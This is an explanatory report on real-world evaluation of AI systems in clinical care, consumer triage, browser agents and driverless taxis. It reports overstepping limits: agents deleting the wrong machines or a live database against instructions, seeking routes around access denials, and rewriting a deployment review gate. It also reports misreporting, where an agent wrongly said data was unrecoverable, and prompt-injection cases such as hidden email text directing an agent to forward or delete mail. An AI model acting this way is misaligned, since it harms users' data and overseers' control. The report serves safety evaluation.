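The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement usually makes a difference between groups harder to detect, so it probably did not create this one. The physicians also saw only the written records, which is a bigger problem because the tool encourages fuller notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fuller notes rather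 than better care.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed a study in two Nigerian clinics in which physicians examined the same patients and laboratories tested for common conditions, so the study does not depend on notes alone. OpenAI funded the Penda study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits, so independent evidence is also desirable.

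### What had to change during the rollout

Penda's first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda rebuilt it to run automatically. At first, the new version checked the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Testers also found that acknowledging one red alert could set off another. Penda also had to relax the standard for a complete patient history, because meeting it would have changed its clinicians' work too much.

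Other problems appeared only in live use. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool had slowed because so many people were using it at once. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Clinicians were also not acting on the alerts. At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group that could not see the alerts. Penda appointed respected colleagues to coach the others and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share then fell to 20%, while in the other group it stayed at 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could easily be due to chance, and 12.7% in the weeks that followed. Testing GPT-4o on written cases would not have revealed that difference.

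Also in the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not tell whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts did not always appear on screen then.

### Whether patients recovered better

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance.

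Patients' reactions can also be misleading. Patients who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate drugs (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted. OpenAI had a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings in April 2025.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed up with a randomised trial of patients' health outcomes. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower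 to 8% higher.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups of clinicians were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 of the 353 patients, and at another they saw 90 of 675. If the tool was more common in clinics where treatment often failed, the raw figures would make it look worse than it was.

The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The best estimate would mean about 2,000 fewer failures a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits, but the trial was too small to confirm a benefit of that size. The tool cost four US cents per patient to run. The trial did find that records were better with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times as high.

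The tool's effect on rare but serious cases is even harder to measure. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a problem in a child who "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medication, and surgery may follow. A few such cases would barely change a 14-day failure rate, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

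### Who asks and who can catch a mistake

The difference in setting plausibly helps explain why the British and Kenyan studies had different results. Penda's clinicians could examine the patient, knew which facts mattered and recorded them in a standard form, while the Oxford participants had to guess what to mention. But the setting can't be credited alone, because the British study used imagined cases, the Kenyan study used real patients, and the two measured different things.

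Clinicians are also better placed to catch a bad answer. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, reviewers examined 1,000 of the model's red-alert outputs. They judged 92% safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician saw those 42 outputs before they could affect a patient. However, clinicians can also disregard good advice. They fully followed the model's advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the reviewers judged their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%.

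A member of the public who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never see anyone who could correct it. Asking a chatbot for help with a doctor's visit they will have anyway is much safer, because the doctor could correct a wrong answer. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists such low-stakes uses, including translating medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for a doctor.

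OpenAI presents the Penda study as a way to close the "model-implementation gap", the difference between what models can do and what they achieve in practice. The Oxford results show such a gap, since users got far less from the models than the models could provide. But Penda closed part of the gap with training, coaching and individual feedback, which a company can't give to millions of chatbot users. The company would have to build the equivalent into the chatbot, for instance by making it ask about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned.

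Urgency is another difference. The Kenyan trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, but a public chatbot cannot choose its patients.

### Emergency triage by newer chatbots

*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, an early test on 37 emergency patients, examined triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Physicians found ChatGPT's advice unsafe for 15 patients when it ran on GPT-3.5 and for eight when it ran on GPT-4. Of the two dedicated symptom checkers, Ada gave unsafe advice for five patients and WebMD for seven.

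OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the service on 60 written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They presented each case in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and asked the service to choose one of four levels of urgency. Among cases with a single right answer, it was right in 93.0% of responses to semi-urgent cases and 76.9% of responses to urgent ones. It recommended too much care in 64.8% of responses to minor complaints, and too little in 51.6% of responses to emergencies.

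That last figure attracted the most attention, but the 64 emergency responses behind it came from only four written cases of severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health recognised the emergency in all 128 responses. The test is good evidence of a dangerous weakness with some worsening conditions, but it can't show that the service misses half of all emergencies.

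ChatGPT Health's explanations show how it went wrong. For the asthma patient, its explanation described a rise in carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Adding test results and vital signs to the cases raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly by preventing overreaction to minor complaints, but did not improve the results for emergencies.

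The researchers also added remarks from family or friends who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the share of responses that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all the changed answers were still medically acceptable, and only about half of the changes were towards less urgent care, so this was a smaller danger than the missed emergencies. Crisis messages also appeared inconsistently when patients mentioned suicidal thoughts.

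Results for newer models vary. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk responses from each chatbot, four from ChatGPT-5.5, eight from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1 recommended care that was not urgent enough. Like the ChatGPT Health test, this study used written questions and no human users, so it can't show whether newer models get more of the necessary information from people.

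### How the answer format changes the result

The most detailed objection to the ChatGPT Health test comes from academics and clinicians in Australia, not from a developer. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that this format measures how a chatbot takes an exam, whereas real users write loosely and can answer follow-up questions.

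The first test used an asthma case written for the study. Five models each answered it 25 times by choosing a letter and 25 times in their own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of its 25 letter answers, but in all 25 of its free-text answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of its letter answers and all of its free-text answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

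If they had stopped there, the exam format would have looked like the culprit. But when they ran the original study's 60 cases through six models, they got nearly the opposite result:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level of urgency, all cases | Emergencies given too little urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
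| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free-text answers now did worst, partly because of the scoring. Every free-text answer counted as a missed emergency had recommended same-day care, which the judges placed in the category "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if certain signs appeared, which a single letter can't express. The safety of such an answer depends on whether the patient checks for the signs and acts on them, and only testing with people can show that.

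Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. They point out that it had failed on one case out of four when given the basic version of each emergency, without the added remarks and other variations. Their results are a strong reason to distrust the 51.6% figure as a general failure rate, but they do not show that the product is safe.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They argued that written cases make the test easier, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Users in the Oxford transcripts did leave out symptoms. But some supplied the missing details later in the conversation, which supports the critics, because a test that bans questions doesn't allow for this.

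### Caution in practical advice

A model may also be less careful when someone asks what to do than when someone asks what the evidence shows. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested this with business questions. Each of six scenarios described a correlation that did not prove cause and effect, such as lower labour costs at firms that had adopted AI. One prompt asked four leading models to examine the data academically, and another asked them for advice to present at a management meeting.

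The models pointed out specific reasons for doubt, such as differences between the firms, in 92% to 100% of answers to the academic prompt but in 7% to 18% of answers to the practical prompt. Nearly all of the cautious practical answers came from the one scenario that asked how to judge the matter. In the five scenarios that asked for a recommendation or a way to justify one, 1 answer in 200 was cautious.

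The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of a practical setting, because the academic prompt also told the models to consider "causal relationships", which is a strong hint. Still, the models clearly had the relevant knowledge and left it out of their first answers. When Okumura asked them to reconsider in terms of causal relationships, between 73% and 100% of their answers were cautious.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) found riskier language when patients' questions invited treatment advice, but only in small, old models. If the pattern holds for current medical chatbots, testers who ask about the evidence for a treatment will see more caution than a patient who asks whether to take it. Testers can check this by asking about the same cases both ways.

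## Agents that act in browsers, accounts and computers

An agent can act directly, whereas a medical chatbot relies on someone to follow its advice. An agent can send an email, buy a product, delete a file or publish a page, often through accounts its user has already logged in to. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early browser agent, lists hard-to-reverse mistakes among the product's new risks.

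An agent can do such damage when an attacker hijacks it or when it misjudges what its user wants. Developers test for these two problems separately.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a form field. A language model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to treat as instructions. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One email contains white text, invisible to the user, that instructs the agent to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address.

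When someone attacks an agent through hidden instructions, the user is the victim and may never see the attack, whereas in Anthropic's 2022 red teaming the user was the attacker. Browser agents are especially exposed because any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry such instructions, and a hijacked agent can open sites, fill in forms and download files.

### The Chrome pilot

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan a browser extension that lets its model, Claude, read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) says the company wanted trusted testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. Anthropic advised them to start with familiar sites and to keep Claude away from financial, legal and medical information.

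Before the pilot, Anthropic attacked the extension with 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, Claude opened an email written to look like an employer's request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene" and deleted the user's emails without asking. With the new safeguards, the success rate fell to 11.2%.

The safeguards included revised standing instructions and early versions of classifiers that look for suspicious instructions. Anthropic also blocked Claude from financial services, adult content and pirated content. Users could grant or withdraw access to each site, and Claude had to ask before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. But Anthropic ran all the tests in an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude skips most of these requests. A user who read every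 request carefully would probably have faced a lower risk than 11.2%, but the tests did not measure how much lower.

The measured rate of 11.2% is also imprecise. If the 123 cases were independent, it would be consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 18%, but they came from only 29 scenarios, so the real uncertainty is wider. The 11.2% is not the chance that an ordinary browsing session goes wrong, since most web pages contain no attack.

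Anthropic separately tested four kinds of attack that exploit how browsers work, such as form fields that people can't see and instructions placed in a tab's title. The safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic had designed some of its defences for these attacks, so the result is good evidence that it fixed known vulnerabilities but little evidence about new ones.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such agents should be released without completely reliable protection (Willison, 2025). This is a strong argument against letting an agent run unattended in someone's main email account, but a weaker one against a pilot with 1,000 warned volunteers, because the small group and the blocked sites limited the possible damage. Anthropic also had a reasonable case for needing a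 pilot, since its staff could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the attacks they encounter there.

Anthropic expanded its Chrome pilot to 10,000 users on 16 September, three weeks after it began, according to the *Claude for Chrome release notes*. All Max subscribers got access on 24 November, and Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers on 18 December. The company's announcements give attack success rates from its own tests, but not how many attacks users encountered during the pilot or whether any succeeded. The public therefore can't compare the test results with real use the way OpenAI could with its forecasts for ChatGPT.

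### Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

By November 2025, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better classifiers. It tested them with an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. About 1% of the attacks succeeded, which Anthropic said "still represents meaningful risk".

One reason is that an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100.

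Real attempts are not independent, which can help the defender. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Attacks must have almost always failed in some test environments and succeeded quickly in others. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without any safeguards, which is a good reason to test an agent in the setting where people will use it.

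Attackers who adapt can study each refusal and improve the next attempt, so their success rate rises. They can also practise on their own copy of a product and send victims only the attacks that worked, which are far more dangerous than the average attack in the test. Even an attack that rarely works can be worthwhile if it is easy to send. An email with a 0.08% chance of hijacking an agent would succeed about 800 times if a million agents read it.

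A fixed collection of old attacks is a poor measure of how well an agent resists stronger ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted essentially all the known attacks placed in connected services, but 91% of a stronger set aimed at web search and calls to other software. In September 2026, OpenAI reported results on 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement was larger against OpenAI's own automated attacker, whose success rate fell from 3.77% against Sol to 0.21% against Astra. OpenAI also uses that attacker to train its models, so the Gray Swan comparison is more independent evidence.

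### General release in 2026

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension is now available on every paid plan. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the company's original evaluation succeeded against its newest models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic has replaced that evaluation with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. The table compares the results. The 2026 rates count only attacks that reached the model.

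| Test | Model and safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 123 cases, August 2025 | Pilot, without new safeguards | 23.6% |
| 123 cases, August 2025 | Pilot, with new safeguards | 11.2% |
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5, with safeguards | About 1% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5, no extra safeguards | 17.6% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5, with 2025 safeguards | 16.7% |
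| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 5, no extra safeguards | 3.8% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 5, with 2026 safeguards | 0% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Fable 5, with 2026 safeguards | 0.3% |

Opus 4.5 looked quite safe in November 2025, when about 1% of attacks succeeded. Newer attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, even with the best safeguards from that time. Anthropic had also changed the model's reasoning settings and the grading, but the stronger attacks probably account for most of the difference. Today's 0% rate could also rise as attacks improve.

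The improvement between models is more convincing, because Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 were evaluated on the same new test. Outside evidence also supports an improvement. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. It also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.3%, and this limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

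Progress has not been steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticised Anthropic for giving this result little prominence under a reassuring headline. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

As the measured attack success rates fell, Anthropic gave the agent more freedom. During the pilot, Claude normally asked a person before taking high-risk actions. Now a classifier checks each action against the user's original request and blocks it if it doesn't match. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes automatic approval as the default in the new side panel, although users can switch back to approving actions themselves. Adult and pirated sites remain blocked, but Claude can now open financial sites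 with permission. It is still not allowed to trade shares, and Anthropic strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time with Opus 4.8 in its internal tests, but it recommends using a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

Anthropic's advice makes sense even if its figures are right. Someone who uses the extension to book restaurants in a clean profile can tolerate an occasional hijacking, but a company that connects it to payroll can't. The separate profile limits what a successful attack can reach, whichever technique the attacker used.

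Agents that run continuously are a harder case because they read new messages whether or not anyone is watching. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents with their own cloud computers and browsers. In its main test, OpenAI ran the agent 100 times, each time sending it 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, the true success rate would be below about one in 5,500, but they all came from one automated attacker, so the rate could be higher. Human testers did find attacks that worked. OpenAI changed the agent's rules in response, but launched with some known weaknesses because exploiting them took elaborate preparation and usually either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

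### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also cause damage while trying to do what its user asked. OpenAI describes a case from its own offices. A user told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It shut down programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

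The user had authorised a deletion, and the agent treated that as permission to delete something similar. OpenAI attributes much of this behaviour to eagerness to finish a task and an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. A prompt injection test would not have caught the problem, because a missing name was enough to trigger it without anyone tricking the agent.

In a better-known case from July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By Lemkin's account, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him the data could not be restored, though he was able to recover it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live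 ones. That separation is more dependable than a stricter instruction, because a strict instruction had already failed to stop the agent.

OpenAI tests for accidental damage by placing a user's changes in an agent's workspace and checking whether the agent overwrites them while working on another task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this, slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at 0.88, and the smallest model in the family scored 0.73. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. An agent can easily avoid damage by doing nothing, so the combined score is more useful for choosing between products.

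These tests contain unusually many traps, and serious overreach is much rarer in ordinary work. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Sol received about one serious flag per 740 tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents did 10,000 similar tasks a day would see about 13 serious flags daily.

### Unwanted actions in a simulated workplace

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a broader test using realistic email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, files or accounts with similar names, and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely, so an agent did not have to choose between failing and causing harm.

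OpenAI ran the test with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions that specify when the model must stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
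| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some rates exceed the overall one, apparently because each covers only the tasks that tested for that outcome.

Astra was much safer than Sol, particularly without the policy. The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half but Astra's by only about a tenth. Astra may already request approval in most cases where an instruction to do so would help, and its remaining failures may be cases where it doesn't identify that approval is necessary. If so, longer instructions won't help much, and developers will need limits that work even when the agent makes this mistake.

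In July, OpenAI scored Sol at 0.98 for asking before financial transactions and 0.99 for asking before high-stakes communications. Two months later, on harder tasks and with the policy switched on, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases. A bank that relied on the July scores would have expected far fewer. Those scores were probably high because the test cases made it obvious that the agent was about to spend money.

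OpenAI also compared its models with Anthropic's on a related computer-use test, whose tasks were again chosen to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives unwanted-outcome rates of 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for Sol. OpenAI gave every model the same basic software and removed the protections its own products normally have. This is a fair way to compare models, but it doesn't show which finished product is safer. OpenAI also designed the test and trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so a comparison by an outside group would be more persuasive.

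### Testing permissions, previews and backups

Permissions are the easiest of these protections to test. If an agent's account shouldn't be able to delete live data, a tester can try to delete some from that account and check whether the system blocks the attempt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend giving agents as few privileges as possible, isolating their workspaces, requiring human approval and recording every transaction. A limit enforced outside the model doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it will still apply during a prompt injection attack unless the agent can find a way around it.

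Agents sometimes look for ways around obstacles. OpenAI tested this by starting each run just after the agent met a barrier, such as a message denying it access. Sol sought another route to the forbidden result in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off its other safeguards. But in the simulation of internal coding work, Astra rewrote a deployment script that had allowed releases only from the reviewed version of the code. In another task, the user asked for a helper that would run every hour to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave it every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Testers should check whether an agent can change its own limits or create another agent with looser ones.

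Permissions can also change during a long task. OpenAI tested dots on 49 simulated tasks in which permissions changed partway through. The agent responded properly in 45, including all 17 in which someone explicitly changed a permission. It did worse on a series of related tasks in which the authorised scope often shifted without the user mentioning it, so that the agent had to work out the limits from context. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe, but an agent that passes a test of single tasks may still exceed its permissions over a series of them.

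A preview of what an agent is about to do helps the user only if it gives the details that matter. In OpenAI's case, the user could have caught the mistake from "delete machines 5, 6 and 7" but not from "delete three virtual machines". A tester can swap one recipient, amount or file name in a series of previews and count how many people notice.

Staff should test backups in a similar way, by deleting a test copy of the data and timing how long it takes to restore. The agent's credentials should not work on the backups. The Replit case showed that nobody should rely on the agent's own report of whether recovery is possible. Backups can't reverse a payment or a document leak, so the agent still needs permission limits or approval for making payments and sharing documents.

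### When people approve without reading

Human approval depends on the agent asking and on the person noticing a bad request. OpenAI's confirmation scores measure only whether the agent asks. People who see dozens of harmless requests a day soon learn to click "yes". If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a user handles 50 a day, the user will see a dangerous one about every 20 working days.

Similarly, clinicians at Penda Health at first often left alerts unresolved, despite their medical training and a red warning on the screen. Ordinary users of a browser agent have less reason to be watchful and may not know what an attack looks like.

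The danger of careless approval is a good reason for agents to ask less often, but not to remove approval. A person who gets one request a week, for a large payment, is much more likely to read it than someone who must approve every click. The agent also has to wait for a person to answer. In simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra usually asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies.

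Developers increasingly let another model make the routine decisions. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer for dots on records of its employees' real tasks. It edited the records so that a permitted action became forbidden, for instance by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed the action. It made 30 such cases for each of six kinds of risk, including data disclosure and financial commitments. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer blocked legitimate work. The reviewer generally performed well, but less so when it was unclear whether the user had given permission, which was also the difficulty in the virtual machine case.

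In OpenAI's computer-use comparison, adding an automatic reviewer cut the rate of unwanted outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol, the weaker agent. For Astra, the stronger agent, it cut the rate by only about a quarter, from 2.4% to 1.8%. A company that already uses a careful agent should therefore not assume that adding a reviewer model will remove most of the remaining risk. To test whether its staff would do better, the company could plant forbidden actions among their ordinary approval requests, under realistic time pressure, and measure how many they stop.

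## Driverless taxis opened road by road

Just as permissions limit what a software agent can reach, a driverless car's operational design domain restricts it to stated roads, speeds, weather and hours. The taxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, are "Level 4" on the industry's automation scale. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that a Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. No one has yet built a Level 5 car, which would drive itself under all conditions.

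A company can often limit where and when its cars run sooner than it can repair their software. In spring 2026 Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes the defect. Waymo had not yet finished a repair, so it tightened the weather limits on where its cars could run and updated their maps. According to NHTSA, every affected car had these changes by 20 April.

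Limits on deployment can also apply to certain hours. After a letter documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether Waymo had complied with a request to stop running its cars at those times of day.

### How Waymo opens new roads

Waymo tests first in simulation and on closed courses, then on public roads with a trained safety driver who can take over. Employees then ride without a driver, followed by members of the public. According to IIHS, public driverless service began in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with limited operation in Austin from 2024. Waymo tried freeways with employees before offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025.

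Each step can reveal different faults. In simulation, engineers can replay dangerous situations without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles the mistakes people make, but the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it would not include situations that confuse software but give people no trouble.

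Tests on closed courses use the car's real sensors and brakes. Tests with a safety driver then expose the car to public streets, where conditions aren't staged. Rides without a safety driver show whether the service still works when nobody is at the wheel to correct the car's mistakes.

Waymo also reviews every new version of its software against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the operation around it. In one comparison, the benchmark is a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, which is a stricter standard than the average motorist. The company then sets out its evidence in a safety case, a formal argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. Its public summary doesn't give pass marks for any of the steps, so a reader can't tell how many road closures the cars had to handle correctly before Waymo opened freeways.

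### How many miles would prove the point

Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.1 per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had that same death rate, r, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be

e^(−rn)

Setting this to 5% gives rn ≈ 3, which is the rule of three again. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, that works out to about 273 million miles, and a rate of 1.09 gives the often-quoted 275 million. If a fleet drives this far without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than the human one.

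A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would pass this test only 5% of the time. A fleet with half the human death rate would still fail more than 75% of the time. One death would raise the distance needed to about 430 million miles, and two would raise it to about 570 million.

No company could do this much test driving before release. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years, and engineers would have replaced the software many times by then. Developers therefore have to open the service with weaker evidence of safety and keep measuring it during operation.

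By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for urban taxis because it includes rural roads and freeways.

Injury crashes are common enough to compare with the rate for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 0.67 per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Over the whole distance, they had about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. They had roughly three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers.

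The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The count includes crashes that were entirely someone else's fault, and even a carefully driven car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

### How Waymo builds the human comparison

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo limits them to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it is studying, leaves out freeways, and then makes several adjustments.

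Crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, where taxis spend much of their time, so Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for location by giving more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading.

Waymo also adjusts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

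Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars in a human fleet each drive 100 miles and hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. A Waymo car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same rate of crashed vehicles, one per 100 miles. Comparing that rate with the human rate of crashes would make the Waymo car look twice as dangerous as the human fleet.

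Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. That is the right comparison for asking whether Waymo's taxis improve on present traffic, but not for choosing between a Waymo taxi and a sober professional driver. Waymo points to a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent car models and 92% fewer than cars in general. Car age therefore explains little of the gap, but the study doesn't isolate sober or professional drivers.

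The best outside check is an IIHS study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 68% fewer such crashes than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, but IIHS still had to rely on mileage that Waymo volunteered and on crash reports from the companies.

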